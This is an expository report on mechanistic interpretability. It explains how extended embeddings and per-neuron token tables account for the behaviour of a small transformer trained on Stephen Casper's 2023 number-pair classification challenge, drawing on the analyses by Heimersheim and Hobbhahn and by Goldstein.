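# Extended embeddings: reading what one neuron computes in a small transformer

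## The network, its task and the parts that matter

Extended embeddings are a tool for working out which inputs make a particular neuron in a trained neural network fire, and why. A neuron here is a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by its own weight, adds up the results, and passes a number on only if the total is above zero. Running every possible input through a small enough network shows which ones make a neuron fire, but explaining why is harder. An extended embedding provides part of the explanation. It is the vector that an input token has become by the time it reaches the neuron, and comparing that vector with the neuron's weights shows how far the token pushes the neuron towards firing or away from it.

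The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks, turning their weights into steps a person can follow. It comes from two 2023 analyses of the same small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), which was made for a competition.

### Casper's challenge

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two trained networks as a challenge. Entrants had to recover the hidden rule he had used to label the training data and explain how the network produced its labels. One network classified images of handwritten digits. The other, which this report discusses, was a transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers into two classes.

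Casper was motivated by a complaint, set out later that year in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, that researchers in the field had mostly worked on models and tasks that they had picked themselves and that suited their methods. A network that someone else has trained on a deliberately awkward rule removes that choice. Casper also didn't try to train the transformer to perfection, reasoning that real models seldom settle on a clean program either.

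Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained the transformer that spring. Casper accepted their account with a qualification, because they had not recovered the rule, and then made the rule public. Rick Goldstein (2023) therefore knew the rule when he studied the same network that summer in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, and he could compare single neurons with it directly.

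The network is tiny by the standards of language models, but small networks can be hard to understand completely. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* offered networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases for complete understanding. Casper's transformer has 262,144 weights in one layer alone.

### From two numbers to one label

Each input is a sequence of three tokens, [x, y, 113], where x and y range from 0 to 112. The constant third token only marks the position where the network outputs 0 or 1.

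The network stores a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the 114 tokens. At each position in the sequence, it looks up the token's embedding and adds another list of 128 numbers for that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any point the residual stream is the initial vector plus the output of every layer so far.

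Next comes the attention layer, of which this network has only one, with eight heads working side by side. Attention heads move information between positions. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the vectors at the three positions, then head h adds this to the residual stream at the last position:

a₁ · W_O W_V r₁ + a₂ · W_O W_V r₂ + a₃ · W_O W_V r₃

The three a's are the head's attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head computes them anew for every input by comparing the vector at the last position with the vector at each of the three. W_V and W_O, the head's value and output matrices, are the same for every input. Their product turns the vector at a position into the vector the head would add if all of its attention went there. Elhage and colleagues point out that the attention weights, which determine where information comes from, can be separated from the value and output matrices,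 which determine what information arrives. The whole method depends on holding the attention weights constant, because that leaves only fixed multiplication and addition, in which x and y each contribute a vector of their own.

Only the last position matters for the answer. The vector there starts out the same for every input, because the token is always 113, so all information about x and y has to arrive through the eight heads. Anything the network computes at the positions of x and y after the attention layer cannot affect the answer, because there is no second attention layer to move it to the last position.

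After attention comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of 1,024 neurons. Each neuron has 128 input weights w, one for each number in the residual stream, and a constant b, its bias. It computes

pre-activation = w · r + b

where r is now the residual stream at the last position after the heads have added their part. The pre-activation then goes through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. What comes out is the neuron's activation. A neuron fires on a pair (x, y) if its pre-activation for that pair is positive, and the pairs on which it fires make up its firing region. When it fires, it adds a fixed vector of its own to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation.

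The MLP's output is therefore a sum over neurons, plus a constant, so each neuron's term can be studied separately. The architecture also gives a stronger reason to look at single neurons. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so no single one of its 128 coordinates has to mean anything. ReLU removes that freedom inside the MLP, because it acts on each neuron's value separately and rotating the values first would change the result. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls such a set of directions a privileged basis and warns that they are not necessarily interpretable. Only experiments can show whether a given neuron does anything a person can describe.

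Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last position's vector into a score for each possible answer, and the network's label is whichever of 0 and 1 scores higher. A neuron's read-out weight is how far one unit of its activation shifts the score for 1 relative to the score for 0. It can be calculated in advance because each neuron adds a fixed vector. Wherever a neuron fires, it pushes towards label 1 if its read-out weight is positive and towards 0 if it is negative.

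The network has no LayerNorm, which in most transformers rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. This makes the network much easier to analyze, because the contributions of x and y to a neuron simply add. With LayerNorm, the effect of x would depend on the size of the whole vector, and therefore on y as well.

The small input space also helps. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and a laptop can run them all. For any neuron, one can compute the exact pair grid, which is its pre-activation on every possible input, and compare any theory of the neuron with it. The grids for all 1,024 neurons contain about 13 million numbers. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list, so any claim about one of its neurons rests on a sample.

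### The labelling rule

Casper's rule computes a score z for each pair and gives label 1 if z ends at zero or above. The score starts at 0 and changes in four steps:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Compute x to the power 1.5, drop the fraction, take the remainder after division by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
4. If z is now below −3 and x + y < 133, add 5.5.

The pairs form a square grid with x running down the side and y running across, so "row 40" means all the pairs whose first number is 40. Three boundaries cross this grid: the curve x² = 200√y, the curve y² = 600√x, and the diagonal x + y = 133. The modulo term in step 3 depends only on x, so it shifts the score of every pair in a row by the same amount.

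In row 40, 40 to the power 1.5 is 252.98, which rounds down to 252 and leaves a remainder of 4, so step 3 contributes −1 along the whole row. Up to y = 61, step 2 subtracts another 2, which brings the score to −3. Step 4 applies only to scores below −3, so it does nothing and the label is 0. From y = 62 to 64, the score is −1 and the label is still 0. The condition in step 1 just fails at y = 64, where both sides equal 1,600. It holds from y = 65, which raises the score to 2 and makes the label 1 for the rest of the row.

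Row 16 is stranger, because a higher score before step 4 can produce a lower label. Sixteen to the power 1.5 is 64, the remainder is 0, and step 3 contributes −5. At y = 0 and y = 1 the score before step 4 is −7. Step 4 adds 5.5, which brings it to −1.5, so the label is 0. From y = 2 the condition in step 1 holds and the score before step 4 is −4. Step 4 raises it to 1.5, so the label is 1. At y = 49 the condition in step 2 fails, because 49² is 2,401 and the limit is 2,400. Step 2 no longer subtracts 2, so the score is −2, which is too high for step 4 to apply, and the label returns to 0. The label therefore switches between y = 1 and 2 and back between 48 and 49, which Goldstein writes as 1.5 and 48.5.

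A ReLU neuron is well suited to a single switch of this sort. *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023), a report written over a hackathon weekend, uses row 40 as the example. If x = 40 contributes −64.5 to a neuron's pre-activation and each y contributes its own value, the total is −0.5 at y = 64 and 0.5 at y = 65, so the neuron fires on exactly the part of the row labeled 1. This is not enough for row 16, because a pre-activation that rises steadily with y can cross zero only once.

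Every row of the grid follows one of six patterns. Goldstein works through rows 111, 30 and 16, and the same arithmetic gives the other three examples in the table.

| Labels from y = 0 to y = 112 | Example row | Switches at |
|---|---|---|
| all 0 | x = 111 | none |
| all 1 | x = 35 | none |
| 0, then 1 | x = 30 | 20.5 |
| 1, then 0 | x = 105 | 27.5 |
| 0, then 1, then 0 | x = 16 | 1.5 and 48.5 |
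| 1, then 0, then 1 | x = 19 | 3.5 and 51.5 |

A row's pattern depends largely on its remainder, which changes irregularly from one row to the next. Row 100, for example, has remainder 0 and is all 0, while row 101 has remainder 7 and is all 1. A picture of the rule therefore shows irregularly spaced horizontal bars, cut off on the left or right by the boundaries. Neighbouring values of y nearly always get the same label, but neighbouring values of x may have unrelated patterns, so a network that labels the grid correctly has to carry information about x almost row by row.

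The boundaries also matter in different parts of the grid. The curve x² = 200√y runs from the left edge to the right edge between rows 0 and 46 and has no effect below that. The curve y² = 600√x bends gradually to the right and reaches y = 79 in the last row. The diagonal affects a label only where the score has fallen below −3, as in row 105, where it causes the one switch.

### How well the network does

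Casper trained the transformer on half of the pairs and reported an accuracy of 97.27%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, like most later work on the network, give 98.6%. Both figures are correct, because Casper's covers only the half held out of training, while 98.6% covers all 12,769 pairs, including the training half, on which the network does better. A reader who ran the published model soon after the challenge appeared found about 99.7% on the training half and 97.5% on the other, which average to 98.6%. In total, the network gets about 180 pairs wrong.

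Those errors are concentrated near the curved boundaries. The network gets the irregular bars almost perfectly right, even though they look harder to learn. Casper singled this out as a puzzle that the first solution had left open. Goldstein found the same unevenness when counting errors by row. The network makes no mistakes on rows with a single label, some on rows where the label switches once, and generally more on rows where it switches twice.

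The training split probably accounts for some of this. With half the pairs withheld, each row still has about 56 training examples, which is enough to show that a row is all 0 or all 1 but may not be enough to locate a switch exactly. If the pairs on either side of a switch at 64.5 are both withheld, that row's training data can't distinguish it from a switch at 63.5 or 65.5, and the network has to infer the position from neighbouring rows or miss it slightly.

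## The first definition of extended embeddings, May 2023

Extended embeddings require holding each head's attention weights constant. In the real network, these weights change with the input, and because they sum to 1, a head that gives more weight to y has less left for x. The vector x adds to the residual stream at the last position therefore depends on y, so no single vector is the contribution of x = 40.

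Elhage and colleagues get around this by imagining two runs of the network on the same input. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second uses those weights instead of computing new ones. The output is the same, but in the second run the final scores are a linear function of the tokens, meaning each token adds its own fixed amount to every score. This holds for the networks they were studying, which had attention layers and no MLPs. Matrices that act one after another can also be multiplied into a single matrix that maps a token directly to its effect later in the network.

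The recorded weights belong to one input, though, so each pair needs its own set. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) instead averaged each head's attention weights over the dataset and used those averages for every input. This gives one linear map for all 12,769 pairs, but the map is no longer exact, as it was in the thought experiment. They tried averaging because they saw no pattern in how the heads' attention varied.

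### From averaged attention to two lists of vectors

The derivation takes a few lines. Call the three positions A, B and C. Write e(x) for the embedding of token x, and p_A, p_B and p_C for the vectors that the network adds for each position. The vectors entering the attention layer are then

r_A = e(x) + p_A

r_B = e(y) + p_B

r_C = e(113) + p_C

Let m(h,A) be the average attention that head h pays to position A, and so on for B and C. Each head still multiplies by its value and output matrices, W_V(h) and W_O(h). The residual stream at the last position after attention is the vector that was already there plus the contributions of all eight heads:

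r = r_C + Σ_h W_O(h) W_V(h) [m(h,A) r_A + m(h,B) r_B + m(h,C) r_C]

Everything here is a sum, so the terms can go in any order. Collecting those that contain x and those that contain y gives

r = Const + W_A x + W_B y

where

W_A = Σ_h m(h,A) W_O(h) W_V(h) W_E

and W_B is the same sum with m(h,B) in place of m(h,A). W_E is the table of embeddings, with one column per token, and multiplying it by x simply picks out the column for x. (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn write the product in the opposite order, W_E W_V W_O, which is the convention when vectors are rows.)

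Const holds whatever is the same for every pair: the constant token's embedding and position vector, what the heads copy from that last position, and what they copy from the position vectors p_A and p_B. The attention layer has no biases, so Const contains nothing else.

Column 40 of W_A is the extended embedding of 40 as a first number, the vector that 40 adds at the last position in every pair (40, y). Column 40 of W_B is its extended embedding as a second number. Both columns start from the same embedding and pass through the same eight pairs of matrices, so they differ only because of the averages m(h,A) and m(h,B). If every head split its attention evenly between the two numbers, W_A and W_B would be identical, and the network with fixed attention would give (40, 16) and (16, 40) the same label. Casper's rule labels the first pair 0 and the second 1, so some heads must have unequal averages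 for the network to label both pairs correctly.

Running every pair through these layers produces one vector per pair, or about 1.6 million numbers. With attention fixed, these vectors all come from two lists of 113 vectors and Const, which together hold about 29,000 numbers. Moving from one row of the grid to another, such as from row 16 to row 40, also shifts the vector by the same amount in every column.

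Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called the vector of a whole pair an "extended embedding" because it combines the two tokens' embeddings, carried one layer further. Goldstein later borrowed the name and added a multiplication by the neurons' input weights.

### How well the network works with fixed attention

The full network labels 98.6% of pairs correctly. Fixing its attention at the average lowers this to 92.7%, which raises the number of errors from about 180 to about 930. The two versions give the same label on 92.9% of pairs.

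Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the model "barely uses" its attention mechanism. The model still needs its heads, because without them no information about x or y would reach the last position. But it can mostly do without the variation in its attention weights from one pair to the next. Removing that variation reduces the number of correct labels by about 750. Most of what follows describes this simplified network, with the full network as a check.

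### Two directions that separate the labels

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next took every pair's vector after the attention layer, giving 12,769 points in 128 dimensions, and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as dimensions. Using all 128 directions changes only the axes and loses no information. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives the two-dimensional picture that preserves the most spread.

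The first two PCA directions separated the labels clearly, even though PCA takes no account of labels. This surprised Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. Two straight lines were nearly enough to mark off the pairs that the network labels 1. Labeling pairs by these lines alone reproduced 97.4% of the full network's labels, and 97.9% of the labels from the version with fixed attention. Most of the sorting is therefore done before the MLP.

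Each line corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called the two directions α and β. To see which side of the first line a pair falls on, one measures how far its vector extends along α and compares the result with a threshold. With attention fixed, this measurement splits up in the same way as the vector itself:

f_α(x, y) = α · Const + α · W_A x + α · W_B y

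The first term is a constant, the second depends only on the row, and the third depends only on the column. A pair passes filter α if the total is above the threshold. Filter β works the same way, with its own direction and threshold.

Each filter therefore reduces to two lists of numbers, one for x and one for y, making four lists in total. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted all four. The clearest trend was in filter β's list for y. Small values of y lower the total and large values raise it, so a large y makes label 1 more likely.

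### Label 1 as "alpha AND beta"

In the proposed mechanism, the network acts as an AND gate, outputting 1 when a pair passes both filters and 0 otherwise. The agreement figures measure several different comparisons.

| Labels produced by | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network with fixed attention | full network | 92.9% |
| Network with fixed attention | Casper's rule | 92.7% |
| Two lines drawn through the full network's own vectors | full network | 97.4% |
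| α AND β, computed from the four lists | network with fixed attention | 97.9% |
| α AND β, computed from the four lists | full network | 91.5% |

The third and fifth rows differ only in where the vectors come from. Two lines work well on the full network's real vectors, but agreement falls by six points when the vectors come from the four lists instead. Nearly all of that drop comes from averaging the attention.

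Still, 91.5% is high for four lists of 113 numbers and two thresholds, given that the grid has 12,769 labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took this as evidence that the network had memorized its training data in compressed form and interpolated between the examples, without learning any equation. They argued that recovering the original rule from the weights would therefore be intractable.

The compression is real, but it is weaker evidence against an equation than it may seem. The network looks up a separate embedding for each token, so it has to store any function of x alone as a table, even if the entries follow a formula exactly. A rule that depends on the remainder of x^1.5 would also produce an irregular list for x, because that remainder is itself irregular. Goldstein later argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. Settling that disagreement requires evidence from individual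 neurons.

The MLP's part in this account is modest. The unembedding can only separate the labels with a single straight boundary, because the difference between its two scores is a linear function of the vector it receives. A region bounded by two lines has a corner, so something has to bend the space first. Two ReLU neurons would be enough, as in this score, where t_α and t_β are the thresholds and c is a small positive number:

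score = c − ReLU(t_α − f_α) − ReLU(t_β − f_β)

If a pair passes both filters, both ReLU terms are zero and the score is c, so the label is 1. If it falls short on either filter by more than c, the score is negative and the label is 0. The real network has 1,024 neurons and may not use this arrangement. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied PCA again after the MLP and found that one straight line could now separate the labels, as the AND-gate account predicts. They described this as a standard job for an MLP.

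### What a sum of a row term and a column term can do

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn mistakenly describe the two filters, written as grids of numbers, as matrices of rank 1. Each entry in a rank-1 matrix is a row number multiplied by a column number, but here the two numbers are added. A grid of such sums has rank at most 2. For example, the grid with rows (0, 1) and (1, 2) has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other.

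The slip doesn't affect their results, but it matters for understanding the filters. Because the entries are sums, changing y from 10 to 60 shifts the total by the same amount in every row, so any two rows differ by the same amount at every y. If the entries were products, the same change could raise the total in one row and lower it in another, depending on the sign of the row's number.

This may help explain the puzzle Casper raised, why the network gets the irregular bars right but makes mistakes along the curves. The list for x has a separate entry for each row, and each entry can be set independently of its neighbours. A whole row becomes 0 if its number in one filter is very low. But to place a switch between y = 64 and y = 65, the row's number has to combine with the list for y so that the total crosses the threshold at exactly that point, and the same list for y has to work for every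 other row.

The additive form also sets a limit on the whole account, which a small part of Casper's rule is enough to show. These are the correct labels for three rows from the earlier table of patterns, at three values of y:

| | y = 0 | y = 24 | y = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 105 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one filter rejects both (30, 0) and (19, 24). It has to accept (30, 24) and (19, 0), because they have label 1 and a pair gets label 1 only by passing every filter. But the two rejected pairs' totals have the same sum as the two accepted pairs' totals, since both sums contain the same two row terms and the same two column terms. This is impossible, because the rejected totals are at or below the threshold and the accepted totals are above it. The same argument applies to any two of the three pairs with label 0, so a filter can reject at most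 one of them, and getting all nine labels right takes at least three filters.

Therefore, no choice of α and β could reproduce Casper's rule exactly while attention is fixed. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attributed the gap between 97.9% and perfect agreement to a practical limit. They had used only the first two PCA directions, and they noted that more directions would supply more filters.

### Checking the account by changing the vectors

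High agreement on the existing pairs could be a coincidence of where the points lie. If the network uses the two thresholds, moving a pair's vector across one of the lines should change its label. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added random vectors of increasing length to the residual stream after attention, and also shifted it along the directions of the two lines. The original lines still predicted the new labels when the shifts were small, but soon failed as the shifts grew. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn pointed out that large shifts produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and that the MLP is only approximately an AND gate.

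In a second, less informative check, they selected pairs with the same total in one filter and confirmed that these pairs lie along a line parallel to that filter's boundary in the PCA picture. With attention fixed, this must be true, because a filter's total is defined as the distance along its direction. The check could therefore have revealed a mistake in the code, but not a flaw in the account.

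Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also suggested why fixed attention gives the wrong label for some pairs. The variation in attention slightly changes the mixture of x and y in each vector, and the full network has memorized the altered vectors instead of the average ones. Relative to the simplified network, the variation would look like noise, which should cause errors mostly near the thresholds. The mislabeled pairs do lie close to one of the thresholds, but any small change to a vector will mainly flip labels there, whether the change is noise or carries useful information about x and y. They didn't regard the plot as conclusive, and Goldstein later found that two of the eight heads matter much more than the others.

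### Causal scrubbing

Their most thorough test used a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed and described in *Causal Scrubbing*. Any explanation of a network implies that some of the network's internal values are interchangeable. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe the method as randomly swapping values that "mean the same thing" according to the explanation. The explanation passes if the network performs about as well after the swaps.

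Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The explanation being tested is that unit A detects whether the first number is above 3, unit B detects whether the second is above 3, and the network answers yes if either is. Since the first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), one should be able to replace A's value on (5, 6, 7) with its value on (8, 0, 4). Units that the explanation treats as irrelevant can take their values from any input. The full procedure makes as many of these swaps as the explanation permits, all at once.

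The replacement values always come from real inputs. Many earlier studies instead replaced a component's output with zero or its average. Redwood Research argues that this can put a network into states it never normally reaches, and that it tests a slightly different network from the one under study. Fixing attention at its average is the same kind of ablation, so it is useful that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also ran causal scrubbing on the full network without fixing its attention.

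They expressed each vector in the 128 PCA directions and used the first two for the filters. The AND-gate account permits these swaps:

- Replace the values in the other 126 directions with values from other pairs, since only two directions should matter.
- Replace a pair's value along α with the value from another pair on the same side of the threshold, and do the same for β, since only the side should matter.
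- If a pair fails one filter, replace its value for the other filter with the value from any pair, since the label should be 0 either way.

The table gives the main results. For comparison, it includes a version of the first swap that leaves three directions unchanged instead of two.

| Values swapped | Fixed attention | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| All but three directions | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| All but two directions | 91.2% | 97.1% |
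| All but two directions, plus same-side swaps for α and β | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Every swap the account permits | 88.8% | 94.1% |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn give 92.9% as the highest possible score for fixed attention and 98.6% for the full network, and conclude that the account loses about four points in both cases. They estimate that using two directions instead of three loses one or two of those points, and that treating each filter as a plain yes or no loses another two or three. A pair's distance from the threshold therefore has some effect on the network.

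The full network scores 99.3% with three directions left alone, which is above its stated maximum of 98.6%. If these scores measure accuracy against the true labels, as stated, then replacing 125 of the 128 values with values from other pairs removed about half of the network's errors, which is hard to believe.

Elsewhere in the write-up, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn say that they measured agreement with the unmodified full network. The numbers make more sense on that reading, because the full network's maximum would be 100% and the maximum for fixed attention would be 92.9%, which is exactly how often that version agrees with the full network (its accuracy against the true labels is 92.7%). If this is what they measured, the account lowers the full network's score by about six points instead of four, but the three-direction result is more impressive than they claimed, because three numbers per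 pair would preserve 99.3% of the full network's labels. It is unclear from the write-up which measure they used.

On either reading, the test supports the claim that the full network's labels depend mostly on a few directions and thresholds. It does not test how the full network gets from a pair of tokens to its vector, because the swaps start with vectors the real attention layer has already produced. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn acknowledge this and say they could have covered that step by matching pairs on their color in the filter pictures instead of their measured value along each direction, but they did not try it. The evidence that extended embeddings describe the full network is still the 92.9% agreement with fixed attention and the 91.5% agreement with the four lists.

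Passing the test also leaves other explanations open. Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, and Chan and colleagues offer no guarantee about a hypothesis that passes. The hypothesis here treats the MLP as a single block that turns two yes-or-no values into a label. Two neurons could implement that block, or hundreds could do it together, each responding to its own part of the grid. The swaps would give the same score either way, as long as the final labels were the same.

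## Reading the sum at a single ReLU neuron

Causal scrubbing treated the MLP as a single unit. In the summer of 2023, Goldstein looked at its individual neurons by changing the definition of an extended embedding. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, he takes Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version, multiplies it by the MLP's input weights, and stops just before the ReLU. Each token then contributes a single number to each neuron, instead of a vector of 128 numbers to the residual stream.

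### From a vector to a number

With attention fixed, the residual stream at the last position is Const + W_A x + W_B y. A neuron with input weights w and bias b turns this into

pre-activation = w · (Const + W_A x + W_B y) + b

Multiplying out the bracket gives

pre-activation = c + f(x) + g(y)

where

f(x) = w · W_A x

g(y) = w · W_B y

c = w · Const + b

The neuron's activation is therefore ReLU(c + f(x) + g(y)). The pre-activation is additive, the sum of a constant c, a number f(x) that depends only on the first token, and a number g(y) that depends only on the second.

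The 113 values of f make up the neuron's token table for x, and the 113 values of g make up its token table for y. The entry f(40) is the number the neuron gets by applying its input weights to the 128-number vector for 40. If two values of x have the same entry, the neuron gives the same output for both at every y, even if their vectors differ. Goldstein calls these tables extended embeddings too.

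Goldstein computes tables for all three positions (3 × 1,024 lists of 113 numbers) but only studies the lists for x and y. The last token never changes, so its contribution is a single number that belongs in c. His formula leaves out the position vectors and the neuron's bias, which also belong in c because they don't change either. Finding exactly where a neuron fires requires adding them back, because without c the two tables only rank the pairs by total and don't show which totals are above zero.

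For each neuron, two tables and a constant come to 227 numbers, compared with 12,769 in its exact pair grid.

The arithmetic is the same as for the filters α and β in the previous account, with w in place of α. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn chose their directions and thresholds by drawing lines through a plot of the data, whereas a neuron's w and b are part of the trained network and its threshold is always zero. Only the average attention requires running the network.

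We stop at the pre-activation because it is the last quantity before the ReLU mixes the contributions of x and y. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can't multiply matrices through an MLP layer as one can through attention, because the MLP's activation function isn't linear. For MLP neurons, they recommend asking what each neuron represents, how the network computes it and how the network uses it. Token tables help with the second question by describing the pre-activation.

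### A neuron with four possible tokens

A made-up neuron shows how this works. Suppose x and y can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the neuron has these tables and constant:

f = (2, −1, 1, −3)

g = (−2, −1, 1, 2)

c = −0.5

For the pair (0, 1), the pre-activation is −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5. Doing the same for all sixteen pairs gives the grid before the ReLU:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
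| x = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| x = 1 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| x = 3 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The ReLU replaces the negative entries with zero:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| x = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row 0 fires at y = 1, 2 and 3; row 2 fires at y = 2 and 3; row 1 fires only at y = 3; and row 3 never fires.

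In any grid of sums, the gap between two rows is the same in every column. In the first grid, row 0 is 1 higher than row 2 in every column. In the second, the gap is 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, so no pair of tables could add up to it. Goldstein therefore leaves out the ReLU when he computes the tables.

The rest of this discussion of firing regions is derived from the form c + f(x) + g(y) and holds for any neuron in the network with fixed attention. Attention varies in the real network, so its neurons can behave differently.

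### Why one neuron can't compute exclusive-or

The sets of y at which the rows fire are always nested. In the example, row 0 fires at {1, 2, 3}, row 2 at {2, 3}, row 1 at {3}, and row 3 at no value of y.

To prove it, take two rows x₁ and x₂, where f(x₁) is at least as large as f(x₂). If row x₂ fires at some y, then c + f(x₂) + g(y) is positive. Since c + f(x₁) + g(y) is at least as large, row x₁ fires there too. So row x₁ fires everywhere row x₂ does. The same argument applies to columns.

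Exclusive-or, the textbook example of a function that one threshold unit can't compute, outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To match it, a neuron would have to fire only at y = 1 in row 0 and only at y = 0 in row 1. Neither set contains the other, so no choice of f, g and c produces this pattern. A single neuron can produce all of the sixteen possible firing patterns on a 2 × 2 grid except this one and its opposite.

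Rows 30 and 105 of Casper's rule conflict in the same way, because row 30 has label 1 only from y = 21 onwards and row 105 only up to y = 27. The network has to use at least two neurons here, or combine a neuron with something else.

Conversely, if the rows of a firing region are nested, some pair of tables produces that region. Let n(x) be the number of columns in which row x fires. For each y, let k(y) be the smallest n(x) among the rows that fire at y, or 114 if no row does. One such pair is f(x) = n(x) and g(y) = −k(y), with c = 0.5. If row x fires at y, n(x) is at least k(y), so the total is at least 0.5. If row x doesn't fire at y, then by nesting every row that does fires in more columns than row x, so n(x) is less than k(y) and the total is at most −0.5.

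This gives a quick test for a real neuron. If two rows and two columns of its exact pair grid form the exclusive-or pattern, no token tables can reproduce its firing region. Otherwise, some tables can, although they may not be the ones that come from averaging the attention.

A single neuron can represent each of the three boundaries in Casper's rule. The condition x² < 200√y is the same as y > x⁴ / 40,000, so a neuron with f(x) = −x⁴ / 40,000, g(y) = y and c = 0 fires exactly where it holds. For y² < 600√x, the neuron can use f(x) = 600√x, g(y) = −y² and c = 0. For x + y < 133, it can use f(x) = −x, g(y) = −y and c = 133. The curves are no harder than the straight line, because a table can hold any list of numbers. The difficulty for a single neuron comes from how the rule combines these conditions.

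### One cutoff per row

Many firing regions are nested, but those with a single switch in each row are particularly easy to read. They occur when the table for y rises steadily.

In row x, the neuron fires at y when g(y) is greater than −c − f(x). If g never decreases as y increases, then once the neuron fires, it also fires at every larger y, so each row has at most one cutoff. A larger f(x) moves the cutoff to the left or leaves it where it is. If g steadily decreases, the neuron fires to the left of the cutoff instead, and a larger f(x) moves the cutoff to the right.

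In the small example, the neuron fires in the four rows when g(y) exceeds −1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 3.5, respectively. Since g takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 at y = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the neuron starts firing at y = 1, 3 and 2 in the first three rows. It never fires in the fourth row because g is never greater than 2.

A single neuron with a rising table for y could therefore match the labels in every row that is all 0s, all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. Its f(x) would be very low for rows of all 0s and very high for rows of all 1s. For the remaining rows, f(x) would put the cutoff where the labels change from 0 to 1.

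The table for x also shows which way the boundary of the firing region slopes. Along that boundary, f(x) + g(y) is close to −c. If g rises and the cutoff moves right from one row to the next, f has to fall to compensate, as it does for x² = 200√y. For x + y = 133, the cutoff moves left as x grows, so f has to rise. Goldstein looks for these combinations of rising and falling tables in real neurons, including neurons 877 and 632.

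Rows where the label switches twice, such as row 16, are harder to fit. A table for y that rises and then falls would work for row 16 alone. With g(y) = −|y − 25|, f(16) = 23.5 and c = 0, the neuron fires exactly from y = 2 to y = 48, where the label is 1.

But the hump fails once other rows are included. Row 21, which Goldstein uses as an example in his hackathon report, has label 1 from y = 5 to y = 52. The neuron must therefore fire at y = 52 but not at y = 2 in row 21, and at y = 2 but not at y = 52 in row 16. The two sets of y values aren't nested, so no table for y lets one neuron fire on exactly the right pairs in both rows.

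Two neurons can handle both rows. Suppose the first computes ReLU(f₁(x) − y) and the second ReLU(f₂(x) + y), and the score for label 1 relative to label 0 is

score = 0.25 − ReLU(f₁(x) − y) − ReLU(f₂(x) + y)

Row 16 works with f₁ = 1.5 and f₂ = −48.5. At y = 1 the first neuron's activation is 0.5, so the score is −0.25 and the label is 0. From y = 2 to y = 48 neither neuron fires, so the score is 0.25 and the label is 1. At y = 49 the second neuron's activation is 0.5, and the label is 0. The entries 4.5 and −52.5 work the same way for row 21. Either neuron lowers the score when it fires, and the pairs labeled 1 are those for which neither fires.

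Goldstein ran into the same requirement when he set the weights of a small transformer by hand. He gave each row that switches twice a separate entry for each cutoff, and fed these entries to different neurons. The neurons all shared one list for y, in which each number's entry was the number itself.

A trained network may not count so evenly. Suppose its table for y follows a straight line that climbs by a at each step, but individual entries stray from the line by up to d. The neuron can then fire when it shouldn't, or fail to fire when it should, only within d/a columns of the intended cutoff. Farther away, the line is more than d from the threshold, so the error can't change whether the neuron fires. For example, if the line climbs by 1 at each step and entries stray from it by up to 3, all the mistakes lie within three columns of the cutoff.

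In his hackathon report, Goldstein suggested that the network makes its errors near the curved boundaries because it has learned only a rough version of y. The location of the errors fits his suggestion, but it fits Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation, which is based on varying attention, just as well.

### What a positive entry means

The sign of a token's table entry doesn't by itself determine whether the neuron fires. In the small example, token 1 has f = −1, yet row 1 fires at y = 3 because −0.5 − 1 + 2 = 0.5, which is positive. Token 2 has f = 1, but row 2 doesn't fire at y = 0 or y = 1.

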